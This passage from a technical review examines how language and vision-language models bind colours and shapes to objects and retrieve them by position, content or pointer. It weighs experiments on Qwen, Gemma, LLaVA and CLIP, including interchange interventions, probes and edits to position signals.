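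The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, since 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to Gemma-2-2B's outputs on the music task. With 20 groups there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of the three indices, and the researchers averaged the model's output over 150 interventions for each. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and tested it on held-out ones.

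Their measure of fit is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. These are the averages over the three possible places of the answer within its group:

| Account of retrieval | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
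| Content and pointer, without position | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.85 |
| All three, with blurred position | 0.95 |

More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from replacing an exact position with a blurred one, before content or pointers are added, so the result corrects the positional account as much as it supplements it. The 0.95 figure describes averages over many runs and doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also leaves out an interaction that the researchers observed, in which the content signal grows stronger near the position signal and weaker near the pointer.

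The mix also differs between models. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the method to 22 models, some of them multimodal but all given only text, using 29 tasks with 20 entities each. Position was the most common of the three routes in every model that applies the same rotary embeddings in all its layers, including the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In models that vary their position encoding between layers, content or the pointer was more common. Position accounted for between 22% (Gemma-4-2B) and 65% (Qwen2.5-72B) of the answers that one of the routes predicted.

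Gemma-3-4B is among the models that rely less on position in text, but Cui and colleagues could change its answers about rows of squares by swapping the position signal in the image tokens. The retrieval method a model relies on most for text is therefore a poor predictor of the one it uses for images.

### A small model trained on text, then images

Buzeta and colleagues wanted to know why some VLMs do better on text-only retrieval than the language models they were built from. They trained small models on a task that can present the same scene in words or in pictures. The text version lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigns an item to each shape. The model must identify the item that belongs to a given colour. If the circle has item a, the answer for "red" is item a. In the image version, rendered shapes replace the list, while the assignments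 and the question remain text. The Shapes task swaps the roles of colour and shape.

The language model is a 12-layer transformer with rotary embeddings and vectors of 128 numbers. With these dimensions, it should have roughly 2.5 million parameters. Buzeta and colleagues trained it from scratch on text with up to eight objects, using 216 colours and 216 shapes. For the image stage, they attached one of three frozen vision encoders (ResNet-152, ViT-B/16 or DINOv3) through a projector and used 8 colours, 13 shapes and again at most eight objects. They then trained the model on a mixture of 20% image tasks and 80% text tasks, and finally on text with the full vocabulary.

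All the variants were perfect or nearly perfect on short lists, so the comparison uses text with more objects than the training text had, up to 32. Some variants also had *noise training*, in which 100 filler tokens separated neighbouring pairs. The model could not attend to these tokens, so they only spread the pairs over a wider range of positions.

| Variant | Average accuracy beyond eight objects | Main route on text |
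|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 37.2% | Positional |
| Text with noise | 57.5% | Positional, with some content |
| Image and text | 69.5% | Content-based |
| Image and text, with noise at the end | 83.6% | Content-based |

Guessing among the listed items would score 11% with nine objects and 3% with 32. The text-only results come from four random starting points. The image-trained results come from 11 runs, because the researchers excluded a twelfth that failed to train properly.

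The right-hand column comes from the interchange method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Buzeta and colleagues keep the names "positional" and "reflexive" but rename "lexical" retrieval *symbolic*, because matching by content can apply to images as well as words. They set the reflexive route aside because the colour comes before the shape in their lists, so the model does not need a pointer. Their use of "symbolic" is easy to confuse with that of Assouel and colleagues, who use the word for position IDs.

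### How each route works in the small models

Buzeta and colleagues worked out what the models pass from token to token by blocking attention between pairs of tokens and training probes at each step.

At the word "red" in the question, the text-only model retrieves the position of "red" in the list. Separately, at the word "circle" in the assignments, it retrieves the position of "circle" in the list and then copies that position to "item a". At the last token, the model selects the item whose position matches the one retrieved in the question. Probes could not read the colour at the word "circle", so the model never represents "red circle" in one place and binds the two words only through their shared position, much as the binding ID hypothesis describes.

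After image training, the word "circle" in the list does take up the colour red. In some runs, "circle" in the assignments then copies the colour and passes it to item a, and the last token attends to the item marked "red". In others, the word "red" in the question attends to the shape marked red and copies "circle", and the last token attends to the item marked "circle". Which version appeared depended on the encoder and the starting point.

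This difference explains the results on long lists fairly well. Training on only eight positions does not teach a model to represent the twentieth correctly, whereas matching "red" to "red" works in a list of any length. But content-based retrieval can become much less accurate when keys are similar. In one of Enouen and Galhotra's tests, models had to pick the correct key from four, each four words long. A version with rotary embeddings throughout scored 97.0% when the keys shared no words and 84.6% when they shared two. A version that relied more on content fell from 88.2% to 57.4%. Buzeta and colleagues' claim that content-based retrieval is inherently better suited to finding information therefore holds only when the keys are easy to tell apart.

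### Whether the images caused the shift

The variants in the table differ in more than whether they were trained on images. According to the paper's appendix, before the image-trained models saw any images, they went through noise training, followed by a text task called Feature Grounding, in which the model reads the list of coloured shapes and names the shape that goes with a colour, or the reverse. This task directly rewards linking "red" to "circle", the step that distinguishes the content-based models from the positional one. The text-only and noise variants were not trained on it. The study doesn't include a model that received everything except the images, which would show how much of the shift is due to them.

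Buzeta and colleagues attribute the shift to translation invariance. A red circle can appear anywhere in an image without changing the answer, so they argue that a positional strategy fails and the model has to match content instead. However, the text-only model also trained on lists in random order, where a pair's position didn't affect the answer either, and it still became positional. A position that doesn't help predict the answer can still serve as a label that connects a colour to a shape. Position IDs work this way in the pretrained VLMs that Assouel and colleagues studied, where the objects' locations also varied independently of their features.

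It is also unclear whether the objects shared an image. The formal definition of the task specifies a sequence with as many images as objects, but the explanation about translation invariance refers to shapes at arbitrary locations within an image. If each object had its own image, the objects would still have an order, but the model would never have to separate two objects in one picture. A later abstract of *Seeing to Generalize* attributes the shift to translation invariance only "in part".

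### Comparison with pretrained models

A model with a few million parameters and about 1,000 words can show that further training can change the route a transformer uses, but not which route a large VLM uses. Large models learn from varied text and images and aren't trained specifically for this one task. Buzeta and colleagues therefore repeated the interchange test on three pairs of released Qwen models, each a language model and its VLM counterpart. The table also gives accuracy on a text task from the workshop version of the paper. In that task, the model reads up to 400 relations and must find the person who likes a given food, then that person's city.

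| Pair | Content-based answers per positional answer | Accuracy on the text task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2-VL | 1.38 → 1.50 | 30.6% → 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen2.5-VL | 1.22 → 1.28 | 34.5% → 39.9% |
| Qwen3 → Qwen3-VL | 1.82 → 2.46 | 48.2% → 63.5% |

All three pairs moved towards content, and a later version of *Seeing to Generalize* reports a similar shift in a fourth family, InternLM 3. But the shift is far smaller than in the purpose-trained models. Among content-based and positional answers, the content-based share rises from 58% to 60% for Qwen2, from 55% to 56% for Qwen2.5 and from 65% to 71% for Qwen3. The paper gives no margin of error for these ratios. They also don't correspond closely to accuracy, since Qwen2 shifted more than Qwen2.5 but gained almost nothing on the text task. Released models can also differ in other parts of their training, so even a reliable shift might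 not come from the images.

The starting ratios favour content over position in all three language models, whereas Enouen and Galhotra found position ahead in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 when they pooled 29 tasks. The choice of task probably explains much of this difference, since they note that the boxes task strongly favours content. A ratio from one task is therefore better evidence of a difference between two models than of how either model usually retrieves information.

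All these interventions used text inputs, which is their most important limitation for the study of VLMs. Buzeta and colleagues did not test whether their image-trained models retrieve by content when the objects are in an image. Their result is compatible with a VLM that retrieves by content from text but uses position IDs for images.

### Tests that can find only position

Some experiments cannot detect content-based retrieval even if the model uses it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) averages the activations at the question over many prompts about the first of two pairs, does the same for the second pair, and swaps the averages in new prompts. Averaging cancels out the content, as it does in the mean-difference edits in the Shapes task, so the edit can change only the index. If the model then gives the other pair's answer, it must be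 sensitive to the index, but neither experiment shows how much a model would otherwise rely on content.

The patching experiments in which Assouel and colleagues swapped two triangles have a similar limitation. A head that represented the missing object as "purple triangle" would score zero, so the scores can identify heads that use position but can't show that a model uses nothing else. Their swap of keys is more informative, because it would have failed if the later heads of Qwen2-VL had matched features.

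Cui and colleagues' test at the last token has a different problem, because the counterfactual image contains colours that are absent from the original, so a copied name or pointer has nothing to match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the content-based route or the pointer needs to match, Gemma-2-2B used position instead. A position-based answer in such a test may therefore overstate how much the model depends on position when the other routes are available. Cui and colleagues' questions are also always about one of the outer squares in a row of three, and in text, position works best at the ends of a list.

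A visual version of the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues would avoid these problems. The original image could show a red star, a blue cross, a green circle and a black heart in a row, and the question could ask for the colour of the heart. The counterfactual image could show a red cross, a green star, a blue circle and a black heart, with a question about the colour of the star. Researchers would then copy the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run. An answer of "blue" would indicate retrieval by position, "red" retrieval by content, and "green" either a pointer or an answer already retrieved, while "black" would mean that the copy had no effect. Repeating the test with a counterfactual answer colour that is missing from the original image would distinguish a pointer from an already retrieved answer. Longer rows would show whether retrieval by position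 also becomes less reliable in the middle of an image.

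## When objects share colours and shapes

A VLM that tracks objects by position still has to find the one a question or caption describes. It does this by comparing the words with the colours and shapes in the image, which becomes less reliable when several objects share those features. Enouen and Galhotra saw a similar effect in text, where models made more mistakes when the keys they had to tell apart shared words. Scenes with shared features are useful for studying binding errors because they can make a model fail even when the number of objects stays the same.

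A small example is a 2 × 2 grid with all four combinations of two colours and two shapes: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The words "red" and "square" each fit two objects, so the model needs both to identify the red square. The four objects can be arranged in 24 ways, so knowing which objects are present doesn't reveal where each one is.

A simplified attention head illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that the head acts at the words "red square" and gives each object a score of s for every feature it shares with that description. The red square scores 2s, the red circle and the blue square score s each, and the blue circle scores 0. The softmax turns these scores into a weight for the red square of

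exp(2s) / (exp(2s) + 2 exp(s) + 1).

If the other three objects shared nothing with the red square, its weight would be

exp(2s) / (exp(2s) + 3),

which is higher for any positive s. With s = 2, the two weights are 0.78 and 0.95. In a 3 × 3 grid, the weight is 0.62 if the objects are all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, and 0.87 if no two objects share a feature.

In the first case, 22% of the head's output comes from the wrong objects, because the output is a weighted sum. If the head retrieves a place, its output blends several places. A larger s would reduce this mixing, and a separate code for every combination of colour and shape would avoid it.

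*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (November 2024), the behavioural starting point for this research, found that a VLM described scenes less accurately as the number of feature-sharing triplets increased, according to Huang and colleagues. Counting, visual search and analogy tasks showed similar trends. A red square, a red circle and a blue circle form such a triplet, and a model could wrongly recombine their features into a blue square. The 2 × 2 grid above contains four triplets and the complete 3 × 3 grid contains 36, while a scene whose objects share no features contains none. The models in that study are now about two years old or older, so its scores are not a guide to what current VLMs can do.

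### A weaker position signal and a partial repair

Assouel and colleagues tested VLMs on their caption-completion task using low-entropy grids, whose objects share features, and high-entropy grids, whose objects are more distinct. In the low-entropy 2 × 2 grid, the caption describes three of the four objects, so any wrong answer that combines colours and shapes from the image must repeat an object the caption has already described. Even so, the models did much worse on low-entropy grids.

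In representational similarity analysis, the activations matched the objects' positions less closely in low-entropy scenes, both at the comma after each description and at the last token.

The result at the commas is more informative than the result at the last token. The caption has already named the object by then, so a poor fit at the commas suggests that the model retrieved the object's place inaccurately. At the last token, a poor fit could instead result from the model selecting the wrong object. Even if the model represented that object's place very precisely, the fit with the correct object's place would be lower.

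Assouel and colleagues therefore tried to repair the signal. For each grid position, they averaged the outputs of the highest-scoring ID selection heads across high-entropy trials that the model had answered correctly. They then replaced those heads' outputs with these averages during low-entropy trials. The table shows accuracy before and after the repair, and how much of the gap between high-entropy and low-entropy scenes it closed.

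| Model | High-entropy scenes | Low-entropy scenes | Low-entropy scenes after repair | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

The repair helped all four models, but at least half of the gap remained in each. This is surprising if inaccurate position IDs are the main cause of the errors. The repair supplies the correct place, so mistakes in retrieving the places of the other objects, or in working out which one was missing, should no longer matter.

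The remaining errors have several possible causes. Heads that the researchers did not edit may still have supplied the wrong place, or the averages may have been a poor substitute for the IDs the model normally computes. Applying the same repair to high-entropy scenes would test whether the repair itself causes errors, because accuracy there would then drop. The feature retrieval heads may also search partly by content. If they use colour as well as place, they could confuse two red objects, which a search by place alone should not do.

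Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B improved least because its IDs were less precise even in high-entropy scenes, where its accuracy was lowest. But LLaVA-1.5-13B was less than five points more accurate in those scenes, yet closed almost three times as much of the gap, so precision is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The low scores are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the grid size for this experiment. Naming one of the objects at random would score 25% in a 2 × 2 grid, close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's 27.5%, but 11% in a 3 × 3 grid.

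The researchers conclude that failures of the position IDs cause binding errors. The improvement shows that the output of the selection heads affects accuracy in these scenes. However, supplying the missing object's location could improve accuracy regardless of what caused the errors, as it could in the experiment that transferred IDs to spatial questions. A better control would use averages from low-entropy trials that the model answered correctly. If those averages worked equally well, the benefit would come from supplying the right location, and there would be no reason to think that IDs from high-entropy scenes are better.

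### Attention to objects that partly match

Haputhanthri and Campbell examined how VLMs represent objects and where their attention goes to find the cause of binding errors. They call a code *compositional* if it reuses features across objects and *conjunctive* if it represents each combination of features separately. Only compositional codes should produce the partial matches described above.

To find out whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a compositional or a conjunctive code, they showed it one coloured letter at a time. They used all 16 combinations of four colours and four letters, placed each at 81 locations, and averaged the image-token vectors over the locations. The similarities between the 16 averages correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a conjunctive one.

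The two expected patterns overlap because every object is most similar to itself in both. If one shared feature counts as half a match, even a perfectly compositional code would have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so the second figure need not mean that the code is partly conjunctive. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B also fitted the compositional pattern better, although Gemma's correlation with it was only 0.62.

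Haputhanthri and Campbell then measured attention in a visual search task, in which the model must determine whether a target such as a green T is present. Each image contained the target and 49 other letters. About a third of these were the same colour as the target, a third were the same letter, and a third shared neither feature. Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed most of its attention to the letters that shared a feature with the target.

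The simplified attention head above would do the same. With s = 2, the target would receive 53% of the attention if none of the other 49 letters shared a feature with it, but only 17% if 33 of them did. Each partial match would receive little attention, but together they would receive far more than the target.

Haputhanthri and Campbell conclude that this interference causes the binding errors. Their explanation predicts this attention pattern, but they averaged the pattern over images and did not compare trials the model got right with those it got wrong. A model might also attend to similar letters to rule them out. A more direct test would be to reduce the attention to partial matches and check whether the model makes fewer errors.

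After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to point at each object before answering, it attended more to the target letter and much less to the others. The model did best when it wrote an object's coordinates immediately before describing that object.

### Binding information in vision encoders

The errors might instead begin in the vision encoder, although Huang and colleagues recovered most of the binding information from DINOv2-Large's full set of patch vectors. Some of that information could be inferred from which colours and shapes are present. After they subtracted this feature information, the full set contained 94.1% of the remaining binding information, compared with 42.4% for the encoder's summary vector.

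The type of probe made a large difference for the summary vector. A linear probe recovered only 0.8% of the information beyond the features, while one that could multiply parts of the vector together recovered 37.9%. The researchers also tried a version that reuses its weights across objects. For a red square, its score is

ℓ(x) = (U_red x) · (V_square x) + b,

where x contains the summary vector, U_red is a matrix that the probe uses for every red object, V_square is one it uses for every square, and b is an offset. This version recovered only 2.4 bits less than one with separate weights for each object, out of a total of 39.9 bits. So the summary vector represents objects to a large extent through products of colour and shape. A later layer that only adds up its inputs would miss most of that information.

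Huang and colleagues also varied how much objects hide one another in rendered scenes from the CLEVR dataset. As they lowered the camera and the objects overlapped more, the binding information they could recover fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. They measured this using the summary vector combined with the average of the patch vectors, so the full set of patch vectors may lose less.

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports a case where binding information exists but the model fails to use it. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each produce a single vector, and the similarity between the two vectors measures how well a caption fits an image. Given a choice between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and the same caption with the colours swapped, CLIP was right 56% of the time on rendered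 shapes and 50% to 51% on two sets of rendered animals, where chance is 50%.

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes on each vector separately to identify an attribute of a given object, such as the colour of the cube. They tested the probes on combinations that had not appeared in the probes' training data. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for image vectors and 99% to 100% for text vectors.

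The researchers compare these results with random guessing among all the attributes, which would score 12% or 25%. But each scene contains only two objects, so a probe that detected only which two colours were present would be right about half the time. A more useful comparison is with encoders they trained to detect features without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's 96% for images of shapes is well above the 66%. The evidence from text is weaker because the comparison score is so high.

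The researchers also showed that a simple change makes much of the binding information usable. They kept both encoders fixed and multiplied the text vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

score = f_image · A f_text

Training A on correct captions and captions with swapped attributes raised accuracy on the rendered shapes from 58% to 95%. On one set of photographs that also tests which attribute belongs to which object, accuracy rose only from 63% to 69%. The missing link between the two vectors therefore explains most of the errors on simple rendered scenes, but it may not explain most of those on photographs.

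Linear probes succeeded on CLIP but failed on DINOv2's summary vector. The number of objects probably explains much of the difference, since Koishigarina and colleagues used two per scene and Huang and colleagues used 18. When Koishigarina and colleagues added more objects, accuracy for image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%. The encoders and probing tasks also differed.

These results don't directly explain the errors of VLMs, because VLMs receive patch vectors from the encoder and don't match captions the way CLIP does. But they show that a model can represent bindings within an image and still fail to connect them to text. That fits the weaker position signal at the commas, where a VLM has to match a description to an object. LLaVA-1.5 is an especially relevant comparison because it uses CLIP's image encoder. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, it did poorly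 at deciding whether an image contains an object that shares its colour with some objects and its shape with the others. But classifiers that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on CLIP's image vectors were right more than 80% of the time on an adapted version of this task, with up to 35 objects.

### Adding lines and symbols to the image

Giving similar objects something distinctive can also help a model tell them apart. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied why VLMs become more accurate when researchers add simple marks to an image. They propose that the marks create *Grounding IDs*, internal identifiers that link an object to its part of the image and to the words for that part. The following figures come from Papernotes' *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, an unsigned online summary of the study.

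The researchers studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, on images of coloured shapes. They drew three horizontal lines across each image to divide it into four rows, and labelled each row with one of the symbols &, #, $ and @. The prompt used the same symbols, as in "Row &". Each object fitted within a single patch, so its colour and shape entered the language model in the same token, which makes them easy to bind. The experiments mainly test how the model binds an object to its row.

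In the main intervention, Hasani and colleagues copied the activations of the objects in two rows of one image into another image, swapping the rows. Activations from an object beside & in the first image were therefore placed beside @ in the second. When asked about &, the model named the object originally beside & in 98% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new location in 2%.

This result could have the same explanation as the swaps in the Shapes task. Each row is also a place, so the copied activations might have represented "top row" instead of "&". A second experiment makes this less likely. The image that received the activations did not contain &, only the symbols !, %, × and +. The model still named the object that had been beside & in 86% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. If & had always labelled the top row, the model might have learned to connect the two from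 the order of the symbols in the prompt, but shuffling the symbols between images would prevent this.

Grounding IDs depend on the content of a particular symbol, so they differ from binding IDs as Feng and Steinhardt define them. They are more like the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in Tulu-13b, where the activations for an option contained its letter. However, the model uses grounding IDs in layers similar to those where position IDs are used. The attention heads that most clearly distinguished the object bound to a symbol from the object next to it were near layer 16, and the model began to favour the bound object in layers 20 to 27. These are close to the layers of the ID retrieval and feature retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL, which has the same number of layers.

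Hasani and colleagues also tested which cues the model needs to describe the objects in an image. The table gives the model's accuracy, as reported by Papernotes.

| Objects in the image | No cues | Text cues only | Image cues only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 46% | 38% | 48% |
| 15 | 24% | 27% | 30% | 46% |
| 20 | 12% | 24% | 24% | 48% |

With 20 objects, using both cues was twice as effective as using either alone, as we would expect if the benefit depends on linking a symbol in the text to the same symbol in the image. Most of the improvement came from the model listing fewer objects that were not there. The share of listed objects that were correct rose from 14% to 65%, while the share of actual objects that the model listed rose only from 45% to 59%. Some of the false objects may have combined the colour of one object with the shape of another, but these figures don't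 separate such binding errors from other mistakes.

The cues also helped with visual search. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 30.0 to 52.3 and GPT-4o's from 49.4 to 80.6. Much of this improvement may have come from dividing the image and working through it in order. An earlier method, which used horizontal lines and told the model to scan row by row, raised the scores to 40.0 and 73.4. Those are gains of 10 and 24 points, compared with 22 and 31 for the cues.

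The researchers then tried the cues on 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and counted how often the models mentioned objects that were not there. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of descriptions with at least one such object, and the second pair gives the percentage of mentioned objects that were absent.

| Model | Descriptions, no cues | Descriptions, with cues | Objects, no cues | Objects, with cues |
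|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 41.0% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32.4% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 23.2% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.2% | 37.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |

All four models made fewer errors, but some of the improvements are hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions became much less likely to contain a false object, but the percentage of mentioned objects that were false hardly changed. That could happen if the cues made it mention fewer objects. Qwen2.5-VL's results are better evidence, because its percentage of false objects fell by a third. However, the number of photographs whose descriptions contained a false object fell by only 26 out of 500.

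The COCO test also doesn't measure binding between attributes and objects. A description that gives a dog the colour of the cat beside it would count as correct, because both animals are present. Hasani and colleagues ran their swaps only on synthetic images, so Grounding IDs are a plausible but unproven explanation for the improvement on photographs. Adding the symbols to the low-entropy grids would be a closer test. If accuracy rose, representational similarity analysis could show whether the symbols had strengthened the position signal or the model was using them as a separate way to identify each object.

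## Do the findings hold for realistic and cluttered images?

Most of the experiments so far used a few simple shapes, evenly spaced on a plain background. Their results could hold for photographs in three ways. A model might also represent where the objects in a photograph are, which researchers can test with a probe. It might use this representation, in which case editing the representation should change the model's answers about photographs. Or the representation might explain the model's errors, in which case the model should fail on the photographs where the representation is weak or wrong. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the others. For example, a model might reliably use its representation of object locations and still make mistakes because it misjudges a colour in shadow.

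### What photographs add

In the grids, all objects are the same size, and each fills its own block of image tokens. In a photograph, one object may hide part of another, and Huang and colleagues recovered less binding information from rendered scenes as the objects overlapped more. Sizes also vary, so a nearby car might span a hundred tokens while two distant cars share one, whose vector would have to represent both cars' colours. Unclear boundaries mainly make it harder for researchers to decide which tokens to edit. For example, a rectangular box around a bicycle also contains whatever is visible through its wheels, so editing the tokens in the box changes more than the bicycle.

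In photographs, a model can also rely on an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. Editing the model's representation of the banana might then leave the answer unchanged. If the banana is green and the model answers "yellow", the error may come from this association rather than from a yellow object nearby.

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) measured how often three VLMs could answer questions about photographs without seeing them. The models chose from three colours to answer questions such as "What color is the handle in the image?" With the photograph, they were right 56% to 83% of the time. With a plain grey image instead, they were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt, while guessing would score 33%. Some of the models could therefore rule out wrong colours from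 the text alone, although this may reflect how common each colour is in general more than knowledge of particular objects.

Crowding can also cause errors unrelated to binding. Chodavarapu drew scenes of one to five flat shapes and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a given colour was present. Its error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five, although the question doesn't require matching colours to shapes. Low accuracy in crowded photographs alone is therefore not evidence of binding errors.

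### Rendered animals on realistic backgrounds

Assouel and colleagues used 200 images from a 3D graphics environment that were closer to photographs. Each showed two animals (camels, dolphins or elephants) in different colours (green, red or white) on a realistic beach, salt desert or museum background. Their positions varied, but one was always clearly to the left of the other. The caption described one of them, as in "There is a red dolphin and a", and the model had to continue with the colour of the other.

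The researchers estimated the position IDs for the left and the right by averaging over examples. They then tried to change one ID into the other in each of the three groups of heads they had found with coloured shapes:

õ = o + α(d_target − d_original)

Here o is a head's output, the two d vectors are the estimated IDs, and α sets the strength of the edit. For the feature retrieval heads, the edit changes the queries instead of the outputs, because these heads are expected to use the ID to search the image. If the edit works, the model repeats the colour of the animal that the caption has already described.

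The edit worked in over 79% of cases for every group of heads in all seven models. The researchers tried a wide range of strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination. They describe no separate set of images for checking that choice, but it is unlikely to explain the result. If the edit only made the model pick one of the two colours at random, it would succeed half the time. With 200 images, the standard error at any one setting would be about 3.5 percentage points, so picking the best of dozens of settings might raise the success rate from 50% to about 60%, but not to 79%.

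A bigger concern is that the predicted colour is always in the caption. A strong edit could damage the model and make it repeat earlier words, and a search for the most successful setting would favour such edits. Editing with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the study reports no such control. The experiment is therefore good but incomplete evidence that editing position IDs changes answers about realistic-looking scenes. It is relevant to attribute binding because the answer is a colour, but it doesn't test cluttered scenes, since the images show only two well-separated animals.

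### Listing the objects in a photograph

Assouel and colleagues also ran a test on photographs from COCO. The ID a model gives each object in a photograph is not known in advance, so they inferred it from the order in which the model listed the objects. They prompted the model with "In this image there is 1. a" and recorded the first two objects it named, for example a car and a tree, discarding cases where it named the same object twice. They then averaged, over many photographs, the outputs of the ID selection heads just before the model named the first object.

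For a separate set of photographs, they gave the model its own first answer and asked for the next, as in "In this image there is 1. a cat 2. a". They replaced the outputs of the 50, 100 or 200 highest-scoring ID selection heads with the average. If this average represents the ID of the first object, the model should output "cat" again. They tested five models from the LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL families and concluded that position IDs also play a role in real-world images, but showed the success rates only in a bar chart.

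This experiment tests listing, not colour binding, since the model never has to say which colour belongs to the cat. It is also unclear what the average represents. The first object may be on the left in one photograph and in the centre of another, so averaging should blur any information about its location. In every example, though, the list has not started yet. If the average carries that information, the model would start the list again and name the cat, even if it had no position IDs.

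Researchers could distinguish these explanations by averaging separately over photographs where the first object is on the left and photographs where it is on the right. If the averages represent places, each should make the model name an object on the matching side of a new photograph. If they represent a "start of list" signal, the model would give the same answer with both.

### Position in photographs of real objects

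Cui and colleagues could test location more directly because they knew where the objects were. They took What'sUp photographs that show a central object, such as a chair, with another object beside it, and merged pairs with the same central object. This gave 1,074 composite images with three objects in a row. The models had to name the object to the left or right of the central one.

The interchange interventions had similar effects on these images and on rows of squares, both at the last token and when the researchers swapped strips of image tokens. This is good evidence that the models use the position signal for real objects. Kang and colleagues had also changed answers about photographs by editing the activations at the objects' names. But the composites keep the simple layout of the drawings, and the task links an object's name to its place rather than a colour to an object.

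Cui and colleagues tested more complex scenes with COCO-spatial, a set of 2,687 everyday photographs with varied objects and backgrounds. The questions ask for a relation, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They averaged the image tokens inside the box around each object and trained probes to tell which object was on which side. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the left-right probes were correct 89% of the time in one run and 94% in another. A probe trained on the What'sUp composites was still correct 86% of the time on COCO photographs, where guessing would score 50%.

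The position signal is therefore present in photographs, but this is the easiest claim to satisfy. A probe can rely on each patch's coordinates alone, because the left-hand object of a pair is usually also in the left half of the photograph. The probes also learned only from examples the model answered correctly. They show that a token's position is easy to read, but not whether the model has linked a colour to the object there.

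### Adding position vectors to photographs

Cui and colleagues then tested whether strengthening the position signal would correct errors on COCO-spatial. A probe has a weight vector u for each direction it distinguishes, such as left. They added these vectors to the image tokens,

xₜ ← xₜ + αu,

where xₜ is an image token and the strength α lies between 1 and 15. They edited every token and used all the directions, so the method doesn't need to know where the objects are or what the question asks.

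Their main results use whichever strength gives the best outcome for each item. Choosing that strength requires knowing the correct answer, so the researchers describe these results as an upper bound. The table also gives results for the best single strength across all items. An item counts as correct only if the model is right with the answer options in both orders. The results cover about 440 items, not all 2,687 photographs.

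| Model | No edit | Position vectors, one strength | Position vectors, best strength per item | Random vectors, best strength per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 77% | 82% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 65% | 72% | 57% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90% | 93% | 95% | 90% |

The result for the single strength is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength on the same errors they used to evaluate it. To check this, they chose it on about 70% of the errors and counted how many of the others it corrected.

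| Images | Model | Relation | Corrected by position vectors | Corrected by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Qwen2-VL-2B | Left or right | 10 of 31 | 5 of 31 |
| COCO | Qwen2-VL-2B | Above or below | 8 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| COCO | Gemma-3-4B | Left or right | 9 of 41 | 7 of 41 |
| COCO | Gemma-3-4B | Above or below | 6 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| What'sUp | Qwen2-VL-2B | Left or right | 15 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
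| What'sUp | Gemma-3-4B | Left or right | 78 of 134 | 17 of 134 |

On COCO, the position vectors corrected 33 of 114 errors, about twice as many as random vectors. The difference is real but modest, and for Gemma-3-4B on left and right it is only two items. The effect is much clearer on the What'sUp composites, where the objects stand in a row. The better Qwen models made too few errors on COCO for a useful test (11 in 279 items for Qwen2-VL-7B and 6 in 440 for Qwen3-VL-8B).

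All of these figures may overstate the benefit, because Cui and colleagues retested only the questions that the model had got wrong. For example, a model that tends to choose the first option would answer the same question correctly with the options in one order and wrongly with them reversed. An edit that made it prefer the second option would fix the wrong answer and spoil the right one, but the question would still count as corrected. Such preferences can be strong. When Chodavarapu gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B true-or-false statements about photographs, the model chose option A about 80% of the time, whichever answer was listed first.

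Cui and colleagues retested every item with the edit at one strength, to compare it with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt made about three times as many correct answers wrong as the edit did, so the edit seems to do less harm. But the prompt also raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 75% without changing its image tokens, so those tokens must have contained enough information to correct many of the errors. The same prompt lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 53% to 46%. Gemma often described the arrangement correctly in its written reasoning but applied it to the wrong object in its final answer.

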